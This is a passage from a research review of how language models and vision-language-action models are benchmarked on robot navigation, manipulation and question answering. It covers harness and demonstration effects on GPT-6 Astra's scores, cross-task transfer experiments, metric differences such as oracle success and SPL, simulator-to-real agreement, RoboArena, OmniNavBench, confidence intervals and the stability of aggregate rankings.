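| LHPR-VLN | long navigation | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

These scores measure adaptation to each task, not zero-shot performance. On every benchmark except RoboLab, which has no training set, the model first studied demonstrations or practised in training scenes. It wrote notes, reference motions and code for each task. Its weights stayed fixed, but every test episode began with those files. For the scores in the right-hand column, the model could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. RoboLab's 57.1% is the closest to an ordinary zero-shot result.

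The earlier results also have caveats. Two of them, on LIBERO-PRO and R2R, came from other teams that also used GPT-6 Astra. The 37.0% on BEHAVIOR may not be a record, since the second-place system in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 41.2% of its episodes.

The model received demonstrations because specialised robot models learn from the same ones. This makes the comparison between systems fairer but transfer harder to see. On four SIMPLE tasks, the model succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% with them, so most of its success did not depend on them.

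On RoboDojo, demonstrations seem to have helped the model mainly with the tasks they showed. Eight of the 42 tasks, the "open" group, have no demonstrations, so the model prepared for them by studying 340 demonstrations of the other tasks. It succeeded less often on the open tasks than on any of the other four groups. But when RoboDojo's own team tested the model with no demonstrations at all, the open tasks were its second-best group, at 31% against an average of 22%, according to the scores that Li and colleagues list. The two tests also used different harnesses and step limits, which may account for some of the difference.

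Extra steps helped when the model could undo its mistakes. With a larger step limit, success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, but episodes took more than three hours on average, including the time the simulator was paused while the model was thinking. Extra steps did not help after a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid. In another episode, the model hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled them off the stand while adjusting them. It also once wrongly judged that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image.

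The research team then changed the harness on RoboDojo. In some versions GPT-6 Astra worked with π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned for the benchmark:

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| Astra alone, setting joint angles | 9.7% |
| Astra alone, setting gripper positions | 15.6% |
| Astra alone, choosing one to four gripper positions at a time | 20.0% |
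| Astra reviews π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with demonstrations | 54.2% |

With the same Astra weights, success ranged from 5.8% to 54.2%. The best version also used about 50 times as many tokens as the worst. A single number for "GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo" therefore measures one combination of model, helper and preparation.

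### One model, very different results

AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 uses the same robot and procedure for ten tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports results for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each language model practised every task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Only the notes and code it had written carried over from practice.

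| Group of skills | Tasks | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning | toy piano, chess, abacus | most models played the full melody in most episodes |
| Pick and place | box to shelf, dishwasher, laundry | five dishes reached the rack in 90 episodes; no laundry ended up in the machine |
| Assembly and tool use | fitting a part on a conveyor, pour-over coffee, watering plants | GPT-6.2 Astra fitted the part every time |
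| Mobility | walking to a goal | every model succeeded every time |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks (the piano, the abacus, the conveyor and walking) and in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six.

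The models probably failed to load the washing machine because they lacked a reliable way to handle cloth with this robot, not because they misunderstood the instruction. "Put all the laundry from the chair into the washing machine" is easier to understand than a request to find checkmate in one move. The groups are also too broad to count as single skills, since "pick and place" covers both a rigid box and a pile of clothes.

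The results are compatible with a shared ability to understand instructions and find objects, and separate abilities to handle different materials, but they don't demonstrate this. If all the models pass one task and fail another, we can't tell from their scores whether the two abilities are correlated. Each model also practised every task, and the benchmark didn't test whether notes from the piano task would help with the abacus task.

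Results on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, showed a similar split. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes separate tracks for following instructions with details such as colour, size and quantity, for spatial relations, and for manipulation such as pouring, twisting and inserting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3 overall and GPT-6 Astra 76.0, just below two specialised robot models at 77.5 and 76.9, according to *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

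The language models and the specialised models have similar totals but opposite strengths. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the best specialised models on instructions and spatial relations. On general manipulation, the four language models scored between 39 and 47, and the specialised models between 63 and 66. Broad training seems to have taught the language models more of the skills that many tasks share, such as connecting words to objects, than of the control needed for a particular kind of contact.

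Robots' Last Exam separates planning from the robot's body more directly. It has 16 complete jobs, such as making a latte or scanning goods at a till. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that nine models attempted each job in two ways. When they controlled two free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot with real joint limits, none of the nine completed any jobs.

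Each model had only one attempt per job and condition, so the ranking is uncertain. The drop to zero still shows that an agent can know how to make the drink without being able to get a robot to make it. Long jobs were also much harder than their parts. Opus 5.5 completed almost half of 80 subtasks when each started from a correctly prepared state, but finished only two full jobs when it had to continue from its own earlier work.

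*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports tests on physical robots that fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra controlled eight robots without demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It folded cloth with one robot arm in two of four attempts, and succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search with one wheeled robot. These samples are small, but the gap between rigid objects and plugs is too large to be chance.

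### Benchmarks that supply less help

The same research team proposes three changes for future benchmarks. Tasks should come from what people need and be worded as they would say them, such as "Could you make me breakfast?" The benchmark should provide no demonstrations of the task, so the agent has to explore an unfamiliar home and its appliances. The simulated world should also keep running while the agent thinks.

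A request for breakfast has several acceptable outcomes, so the score would depend on what the agent served and when. Toast might earn half the credit of a full breakfast, and a meal served after the resident has left would earn less. The agent would also have unstated duties, like closing the refrigerator and turning off the stove. An ordinary check of the final state can miss these. In one BEHAVIOR task, bacon counts as cooked once it has been hot enough, even if it later burns.

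The team tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated apartment, where it left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. It correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but was so slow that the egg charred. Because it hadn't worked out where the robot needed to stand, it also let go of a refrigerator door to reach the bacon inside, and the door swung shut. These are a few selected episodes without a success rate.

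Removing the demonstrations would bring such scores much closer to measuring zero-shot transfer, but would also make them harder to produce. The team notes that results depend on server speed when the clock keeps running, and that a program or model has to judge outcomes, such as a burned egg, that simulators still represent crudely.

### Carrying lessons from one task to another

Saved notes and code allow a cleaner test of transfer because the model's weights stay fixed and researchers can read exactly what passes from one task to the next. Such a test can show what a particular experience added, but not where the model's original ability came from.

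In the experiment by Li and colleagues with related and mismatched sources, a few of the 12 target tasks produced nearly all of the average gains:

| Target task | No material | Related material (source) | Mismatched material (source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0% | 100% (stack bowls) | 83% (swap T) |
| Swap T | 0% | 0% (swap blocks) | 100% (stack blocks) |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 40% (plug in charger) | 0% (classify objects) |
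| Classify objects | 0% | 20% (classify by language) | 0% (insert tubes) |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 17% (stack blocks) | 0% (swap blocks) |
| Pour liquid into cup | 0% | 0% (pour by language) | 17% (fill pen holder) |
| Six other targets, average | 3% | 3% | 3% |

More than 90% of the gain from mismatched sources came from two tasks, stacking blocks and "swap T", each of which served as the source for the other. Judging by their names, both involve picking up solid pieces and putting them down somewhere else, so they may not be mismatched. The "related" source for swap T was a poor one because it came from swapping blocks, a task at which the agent scored zero even with its own saved material.

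The comparison therefore doesn't show that unrelated experience is as good as related experience. A routine for gripping and carrying a block may help with any task that needs it, whatever the task is called. To test this, researchers would have to compare sources of equal quality, for example by using only tasks the agent had learned to complete, and define relatedness by the movements involved.

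In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie and colleagues found that material from a different task had mixed effects on success but reduced the average time from 86 to 66 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 77 to 44 minutes for Claude Opus 5.

They also tried adding other tasks' material to material from the target task itself:

| Model | Same-task material only | Other tasks' material allowed |
|---|---|---|
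| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 52.5% |

With 40 attempts per score, none of the four changes exceeds its margin of error. The second condition also let the model choose up to three sets of material instead of one, so even a reliable gain could have come from the additional material.

*EmbodiExp*, by Gu and colleagues, provides firmer evidence, though for a narrower kind of transfer. Its memory stores experience in small pieces, each describing a subgoal, the conditions it requires, how to achieve it and what should be true afterwards. An agent might use one piece to pick up a hammer, confirm that it holds the hammer, and then use a piece from a different episode to put it down.

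To test EmbodiExp, a memory method, Gu and colleagues divided the episodes into three parts, built a memory from two of them, froze it and tested it on the third. They repeated this until they had tested every episode. On EB-Habitat, the memory turned 62 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. EmbodiExp reached 68% success, against 52% to 58% for six other memory methods, so having a memory doesn't by itself explain the full gain. On VIGIL, a benchmark with more basic commands, success rose from 31.6% to 40.8%.

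The memory always came from the same environment as the test, with the same commands and similar kinds of task. An agent could benefit by learning, for instance, that it must stand next to an object in that simulator before picking it up, but this may not help at all on another robot.

None of the three experiments moved material between task families. Those by Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues covered only manipulation, and the one by Gu and colleagues covered only household tasks that combine searching with handling objects. The 12-benchmark study of GPT-6 Astra covered both navigation and manipulation, but the model prepared separate files for each task. It remains unknown whether notes from navigation would help the same model control a robot arm or answer questions about a building.

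### Three explanations for the models' ability

General-purpose models might control robots well because broad training transfers to physical tasks. Their developers might also have trained them on robots without saying so, or the harness, the preparation and the generous budgets might account for much of their success.

There is strong evidence that the harness affects performance. Without demonstrations or practice, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% on RoboDojo with a bare task description, 13.4% when Li and colleagues added a guide to each task, and 22.5% in the RoboDojo team's own harness. On a set of dexterous robot hands, it failed three out of three grasping attempts, then succeeded in three out of three after a person wrote grasping scripts for it. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a similar finding from CaP-X, a benchmark on which coding agents' success depended on the commands that designers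 provided. Yang and colleagues report in their comparison of manipulation benchmarks that in November 2026 RoboDojo stopped ranking entries that break its rules for agents, for example by putting task-specific solution guides in the prompt.

But a good harness is not enough. Li and colleagues gave several models the same commands, budgets and saved material:

| Model | No saved material | Material saved by GPT-6 Astra |
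|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, less reasoning | 4.3% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 5.5% |

Preparation helped every model, and the strongest model gained most. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also cites an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra ranked first among RoboDojo's public entries, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. So the newer model has some ability that the older ones lack, even if a harness determines how much of it appears.

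It is much harder to tell where that ability came from. Researchers who report that GPT-6 Astra had no robot-specific training can vouch only for what they did themselves. Playground reasonably suspects that developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but its Robot Intelligence Index can't confirm this. OpenAI has published a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content under the EU's AI Act. Such a summary would settle the question only if it stated whether the data included robot recordings or practice in robot simulators, and for which tasks.

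The models' behaviour gives mixed clues about whether their robot skills transferred from general training. On a physical two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra had to put a flower in a vase whose mouth it couldn't see, so it moved its free arm until the wrist camera on that arm showed the opening. People who operate robots to record demonstrations rarely do this, because they can watch the scene directly. The model therefore probably didn't learn it by copying such recordings, but it could have learned it through trial and error in a simulator. The model's weak manipulation on RoboColiseum also fits broad training better than intensive training on robot arms, although it could still have had some robot training that wasn't enough to overcome this weakness.

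*Butter-Bench* (2025), which tests language models that control a robot, found no improvement from fine-tuning for embodied reasoning. The best models at the time scored 40%, compared with 95% for people. Models have improved greatly since, so the finding about fine-tuning may no longer hold.

The three explanations make different predictions for experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | Broad training | Undisclosed robot training | Harness and budget |
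|---|---|---|---|
| Give an older model the newest harness and budget | it stays well behind | it stays well behind | it nearly catches up |
| Use a new robot, designed after the model's release | small drop | large drop | small drop if the harness suits the robot |
| Retrain the model without any robot data | small drop | large drop | small drop |

Li and colleagues have partly run the first experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-6 Astra's saved material, did better than an unprepared GPT-6 Astra but much worse than a prepared one. The difference on RoboDojo therefore comes partly from preparation and partly from the model.

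For the second, researchers would need a robot with unusual proportions or joints, and full documentation for the model to read. The new robot might simply be harder to use, so they should also measure how well people can operate it by remote control. Existing tests on many robots don't provide this evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra has moved a game piece with four robots in RoboColiseum, but all four were existing designs, and each needed its own description of its joints and tools.

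Only a developer can run the third experiment, because it requires the original training data. Smaller models would be enough. A developer could train two that differ only in whether they were trained on robot data, and publish their scores on navigation, manipulation and question answering.

Outsiders can still test transfer between task families in a finished model by adapting the invented-names test to use saved notes. The model would explore a simulated home, learn the names and save notes, which a fresh copy would then use while controlling an arm. Other copies would get notes of the same length about a different home, notes from manipulation practice, or no notes. If the notes about a different home helped just as much, the benefit would more likely come from general advice than from the names.

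## Why are scores from different tasks, robots and simulators hard to compare?

Researchers have to compare scores from different task families to find out whether a skill carries over from one to another. But a score of 60% in navigation may not mean the same as 60% in manipulation, and even two papers that use the same test may count successes differently.

### Success conditions

OneVLA scored 58.2% on RxR and Qwen-VLA scored 59.6%, which looks like a near tie. However, Zhang and colleagues reported oracle success for OneVLA, while the figure in *Qwen-VLA* is a success rate, which also requires the agent to stop at the goal. The R2R results show how much this matters:

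| Model | R2R, oracle success | R2R, success | RxR, oracle success | RxR, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneVLA | 68.6% | not reported | 58.2% | not reported |
| Qwen-VLA | 69.0% | 57.5% | not reported | 59.6% |

OneVLA's 68.6% on R2R is oracle success, while Qwen-VLA's 57.5% is success rate, so the 11-point difference does not show that OneVLA is better. Their oracle success is almost the same. On RxR, the papers give no common metric for the two models. Four other navigation models appear in both papers, and their oracle success on RxR is about 3 to 4 points above their success rate. If OneVLA's gap were similar, its success rate would be about 54–55%. This estimate is rough because the gap varies between models. On R2R, it is 11.5 points for Qwen-VLA but 6 to 9 for the other four.

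The simplest remedy is to report both scores. The permitted distance from the goal also differs between tests, so Anderson and colleagues' working group suggested showing how an agent's SPL changes with that distance. Researchers could also publish where each agent stopped and where each object ended up, so that others could apply their own success condition without running the agent again.

### Guessing

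A model that picks at random from four answers is right 25% of the time, whereas a robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup. A chance-corrected score removes this advantage:

$$\text{chance-corrected score} = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

Here *s* is the agent's score and *g* is the score from guessing. An agent that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly gets (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%. An agent that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

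For free-form questions, *g* is harder to determine. On EQA v1, a method that never entered the house answered 48.45% of questions correctly, and the best published agent scored 53.58%. If *g* is 48.45%, the agent's corrected score is only 10%. The best choice for *g* is therefore the score of a strong baseline that lacks the information the test is meant to require. Navigation needs such a baseline too, since an agent that sets off in a random direction sometimes reaches its goal.

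### Action interfaces

OneVLA and Qwen-VLA also act differently on the same navigation test. OneVLA chooses from four simple commands, while Qwen-VLA predicts a series of eight waypoints, or positions to move to. The differences can be larger in manipulation. GPT-6 Astra did better on RoboDojo when it set gripper positions than when it worked out joint angles, and an agent with a ready-made "pick up" command has even less to do.

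Researchers could run each agent through several interfaces, but some agents can use only one. They could also measure how much each interface allows by having a script that knows the position of every object attempt the same tasks through each one. If the script succeeds 95% of the time with named skills and 60% with joint commands, an agent that scores 57% is close to the script's level if it uses joint commands, but has a lot of room to improve if it uses named skills.

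### Bodies and sensors

In the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), the larger version of the navigation model succeeded in 73.4% of RxR episodes with one camera and 76.5% with a panoramic view. This 3.1-point difference is bigger than the 2.5-point lead that Zhang and colleagues reported for OneVLA over the best earlier navigation model on RxR. A small lead on a leaderboard could therefore come from an extra camera.

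A robot's size can change the success condition. Anderson and colleagues recommended requiring an agent to stop within twice its body width of the goal. A robot 0.2 m wide would have to stop within 0.4 m, and one 0.6 m wide within 1.2 m. If both stop 1 m away, only the wider one succeeds. The rule is sensible for judging each robot, since a wide robot can't get as close to a wall, but it makes their success rates harder to compare.

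The working group asked researchers to state which sensors an agent uses, including any perfect information about its own position. Researchers also need to run several agents on each robot, all on the same episodes, to separate the effect of the robot's body from that of the agent.

### Steps, time and money

Large language models and small VLAs can have very different running costs. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a VLA that runs 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card. The best language model on RoboDojo-RC cost about $115 per completed task. Scores also depend on the step limit, and raising it roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success on simulated RoboDojo.

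An agent's score also depends on how many demonstrations and how much practice it has had. Anderson and colleagues wanted researchers to state how much experience an agent had of the test building. They proposed testing agents after, for example, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 m of exploration, and plotting success against distance explored. Researchers could plot success against money spent in the same way. One system might succeed 40% of the time at $1 per attempt and 45% at $100, while another succeeds 10% of the time at $1 and 80% at $100. The better choice depends on the budget, which a single score at either price would not show.

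Kadam and Parsa list model size, inference speed and hardware for the 22 vision-language-action models they compare. These figures are useful, but they don't show how success would change with more time or computing power.

### Simulators and real robots

Simulators don't always agree on which robot model is better. The *Qwen-VLA* paper has results for π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, in several simulators and on a real two-armed robot called ALOHA:

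| Test | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated, one arm) | 63.2% | 46.9% |
| RoboCasa (simulated humanoid) | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, easy version (simulated, two arms) | 47.6% | 82.7% |
| ALOHA (real, two arms) | 28.6% | 71.6% |

Someone who had seen only the first two rows would have chosen GR00T for the real robot, where π0.5 did much better. The robots and tasks differed, and developers had fine-tuned each model separately for each test, so this doesn't prove that those simulators are inaccurate. A fair check of a simulator requires the same policies, robot and tasks in simulation and in the real world.

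Researchers usually measure agreement in two ways. Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated scores follow a straight line when plotted against the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the errors in the ranking are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; v_{ij}\,\lvert r_i - r_j \rvert$$

*N* is the number of policies and *r* is a policy's real score. *v* is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest real gap that the simulator got the wrong way round. Here is an invented example with four policies:

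| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real robot** | 80% | 60% | 55% | 20% | – | – |
| **Simulator X** | 50% | 35% | 31% | 5% | 1.00 | 0 points |
| **Simulator Y** | 78% | 54% | 62% | 22% | 0.98 | 2.5 points |
| **Simulator Z** | 60% | 80% | 55% | 20% | 0.79 | 10 points |

Simulator X is perfect by both measures, but its scores are 15 to 30 points lower than the real ones. It would be good for choosing a policy but bad for predicting how often the policy will succeed. Simulator Y's scores are much closer, but it ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order.

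A correlation also depends on which policies researchers include. The wrong policy scores highest in Simulator Z, but the simulator's correlation is still 0.79, largely because Policy 4 is bad and gets a low score there. Without Policy 4, the correlation is −0.14. A high correlation is therefore more convincing if the policies are close in quality. Researchers should also report the average error in the scores.

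OneVLA beat UniVLA in both navigation and manipulation, in simulation and on real robots. This is encouraging, but two policies are too few to check whether simulation ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests, because a random ranking of two would be right half the time.

### RoboArena

Results from real robots are hard to compare because no two laboratories have the same lighting, tables and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require everyone to use the same tasks. An evaluator arranges a scene, makes up a task and runs two policies without knowing which they are. The starting conditions have to match closely only between those two runs. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better and why.

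A statistical model turns the preferences into a ranking. It sorts the tasks into hidden groups of different difficulty, because a task that both policies find impossible says little about which is better:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr]$$

σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory and θ is a policy's overall ability. For each group *t*, ν is its share of the tasks, τ is its difficulty, and ψ is how much better or worse a policy does on it than usual. The formula gives the probability that A solves the task and B doesn't, averaged over the groups. In practice, the researchers also allow for ties.

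Seven universities used the system to compare seven policies for the same type of robot arm. Evaluators made 612 paired comparisons and, after each one, ran the other five policies on the same task. Together, these 4,284 runs provided a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

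The comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking comes from the same scenes and tasks as the paired comparisons. The conventional test used different tasks, so it could disagree with the reference even if it measured performance on its own tasks accurately. A ranking based on new tasks chosen by other evaluators would be a fairer reference.

RoboArena also allows less experimental control. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to isolating the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera. Their results also cover only one robot platform. A ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, since the best of seven policies may still fail most of the time.

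### OmniNavBench

In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to standardise conditions for several navigation tasks and robots. Every instruction in their benchmark, OmniNavBench, combines at least two tasks, such as finding an object and then following a person. Some episodes also include a question or require the robot to keep away from people. People recorded the benchmark's 1,779 routes by steering the robots through 170 simulated environments. The robots are the wheeled Carter, the four-legged Aliengo and the humanoid H1.

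Sun and colleagues tested four existing models without further training. These are the results for the two with the highest success rates:

| Model | Robot | Success | Oracle success | Sub-tasks completed | Partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | Carter | 1.9% | 9.7% | 2.9% | 38.9% |
| Uni-NaVid | Aliengo | 2.0% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Uni-NaVid | H1 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 2.1% | 29.0% |
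| OmniNav | Carter | 2.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| OmniNav | Aliengo | 8.7% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 35.3% |
| OmniNav | H1 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 24.8% |

The percentages are consistent with about 100 episodes per robot, so a 2% success rate means about two successes. Uni-NaVid on the Aliengo got near the final goal in more than a quarter of episodes but rarely stopped there. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that agents have trouble recognising when they have finished.

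They also conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out several tasks in a row, because partial progress is much higher than success. This is weak evidence, because on most sub-tasks an agent can score partial progress without moving. The score is the permitted distance divided by the closest distance the agent reached, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that starts 9 m from a landmark and has to get within 3 m scores 3/9, or 33%, if it never moves. The models completed no more than 3% of their sub-tasks, so they may simply be bad at the individual tasks. The score of an agent that stands still would show how much of the partial progress comes from the models' actions.

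The success rate is also flawed because it requires only that the agent stop within 2 m of the final goal. On the Carter, OmniNav succeeded in about 2% of episodes without completing a single sub-task.

Differences between the robots' scores are hard to interpret. During navigation, the Aliengo's camera is 0.22 m above the floor and the H1's is 1.36 m. Falls accounted for 60–80% of failures on the H1, and falls depend partly on the walking controller, which the benchmark supplies. The Aliengo's episodes also include stair climbing, which is rare in the other robots' episodes. The benchmark still improves on separate tests, because all four models use the same simulator, robots and scoring rules.

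Question answering makes up only 6% of OmniNavBench's sub-tasks. Three of the four models have no score for it, and the fourth, Uni-NaVid, answered at most 8% of questions correctly. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected word, so "it could be red, blue or green" would pass when the answer is "red". A full test of embodied question answering would need more questions, a stricter grader and a baseline that never sees the building.

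Manipulation would require much bigger changes. The Carter and the Aliengo have no arms in this benchmark, and half of the environments are scans, which rarely contain separate objects or working doors. Designers would have to add objects that robots can move, success conditions for where those objects end up, and a shared way to command different arms. They would also need new demonstrations of grasping, because the recorded routes contain only positions and headings over time. A robot without an arm should be marked "not applicable" for manipulation rather than given a zero, which would lower its average for a task it can't attempt.

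### How many trials?

Even under identical conditions, a score from a few trials is uncertain. The usual margin of error fails when every trial succeeds, because it gives an interval with no width. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

$\hat p$ is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The intervals shrink slowly as the number of trials grows:

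| Trials | 95% interval if 60% succeed | 95% interval if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31–83% | 72–100% |
| 50 | 46–72% | 93–100% |
| 500 | 56–64% | 99–100% |

Tests on real robots often have only about ten trials, which can show that a robot usually succeeds at an easy task but are too few to separate a mediocre robot from a good one. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran OneVLA ten times in each of four real navigation settings.

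Simulators make it easier to run many trials. *TurboVLA* reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 LIBERO trials, or 97.6%, with a confidence interval from 96.8% to 98.2%. This interval applies to the 40 tasks in the test, not to new ones. Scores for single tasks are much less certain, even with 100 trials. The same model put a can in a basket 72% of the time in ordinary scenes and 77% in randomised scenes, which should be harder. The 5-point difference is well within its margin of error of about 12 points.

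### A ranking that changes with the formula

Suppose researchers have precise scores for two agents in all three task families and want one overall number. They could simply average the scores, but differences in difficulty and guessing would remain. A reference-normalised score measures how far the agent has got from a baseline to a reference, such as human performance:

$$\text{reference-normalised score} = \frac{s - b}{r - b}$$

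Here *s* is the agent's score, *b* is the baseline and *r* is the reference. Anderson and colleagues recommended measuring human SPL on each dataset for a similar reason, to show what counts as a good score there.

In this invented example, people score 90% at navigation, 50% at manipulation with a remote-controlled robot, and 85% at EQA. Each EQA question has four options, so the baseline from random guessing is 25%. The other two baselines are zero.

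| | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 60% | 68% | B |
| Manipulation | 24% | 40% | B |
| EQA | 75% | 55% | A |
| **Plain average** | 53.0 | 54.3 | B |
| **Average after chance correction** | 50.2 | 49.3 | A |
| **Average after reference normalisation** | 66.0 | 68.5 | B |

Chance correction changes the EQA scores to 66.7% for A and 40.0% for B, which widens A's lead on EQA and puts A first overall. Using human references doubles the manipulation scores to 48% for A and 80% for B, which puts B first overall again.

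Each formula in effect weights the task families differently. After chance correction, one raw point on the EQA test becomes 1.33 points. After reference normalisation, one raw point becomes 1.11 points in navigation, 2 in manipulation and 1.67 in EQA. The manipulation weight depends on the skill of the robot's operators. If more skilled operators had scored 70% instead of 50%, A would lead 61.4 to 60.9.

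Normalisation also magnifies chance variation. With 500 trials per family, the margin of error for the difference between the two agents is about 3.4 points for the plain average and 5.4 points after reference normalisation. None of the three rankings in the table would be reliable.

### Diversity and stability

Adding more varied tasks might seem likely to make an overall ranking more dependable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found the opposite in 18 benchmarks for language and vision. They defined diversity as disagreement between the tasks' rankings:

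$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

A benchmark's diversity, calculated from the sum of each model's ranks over all tasks, is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. Researchers compared diversity with sensitivity, which is how far an irrelevant change can shift the overall ranking. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. None combined high diversity with low sensitivity better than a simple mixture of a benchmark that repeats one task and one that ranks models at random.

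Seven of the benchmarks average the models' scores. For these benchmarks, a change is irrelevant if it keeps the models in the same order on every task. If designers added impossible episodes to the navigation test in the example above until two-thirds of its episodes were impossible, the navigation scores would fall to 20% for A and 22.7% for B. B would still be better at navigation, but A would now have the higher plain average, 39.7 to 39.2.

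The other 11 benchmarks avoid this problem by using only rankings. Most of them score a model by how often it beats the others, so adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie for first place. They then add a weak model, which doesn't change the order of the original models on any task. The first model beats it on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine, so the second model now leads.

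A benchmark for navigation, manipulation and question answering would be diverse by design, so its rankings are likely to be unstable too. The study doesn't prove that every diverse benchmark must be unstable, since it measured the effect of changes chosen to disturb the ranking as much as possible, and none of its benchmarks involved robots.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a stable ranking is possible. It treats measures such as accuracy and speed as voters, and ranks one model above another if the first does better on most measures. The resulting ranking can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, and this happened in 51 of the 57 subjects of a language benchmark.

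Rankings can't go in circles if the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For embodied agents, the line might run from navigation specialists to manipulation specialists, with generalists in between. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or 41%. So a stable ranking is sometimes possible, but researchers have to check for the pattern first.

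### Publishing a profile

A profile lists an agent's score in each task family instead of combining them. It avoids arbitrary weights and shows details lost in an average, such as Agent A's weakness in manipulation. Each score should come with its number of trials, a baseline, a human reference if there is one, and the interface, sensors and budget. Readers can then calculate any of the averages above.

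Profiles can still support some overall rankings. If one agent is better than another in all three families, it ranks higher under any positive weights a reader chooses. Neither agent A nor agent B is better in all three, so the choice between them depends on the job. B is better for fetching and carrying, and A is better for answering questions about a building.

The main objection to reporting scores separately is that people choosing between many agents want one number, and will probably make one up if researchers don't provide it. Researchers can provide an average for a specific use, weighting each task by how often that use requires it. A low weight for question answering is easy to justify for a robot that mostly moves objects, but would make little sense for a museum guide.

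## Is cross-task transfer a good measure of progress?

Francis and colleagues suggested zero-shot tests between tasks as a way to track the whole field. They reasoned that a model that can ground language should be as capable at manipulation as at navigation. They also made a weaker claim, that agents with relevant training should have an advantage on similar tasks they haven't seen. The proposal rests on three premises, although they don't set it out this way:

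- Navigation, manipulation and question answering share skills, such as language grounding.
- Transfer reveals those skills: an agent that has one will carry it over to a new task, and an agent that lacks it won't.
- Progress consists of gains in shared skills.

The evidence supports a weak version of each premise, which is enough to make transfer a useful test but not a good overall measure of progress.

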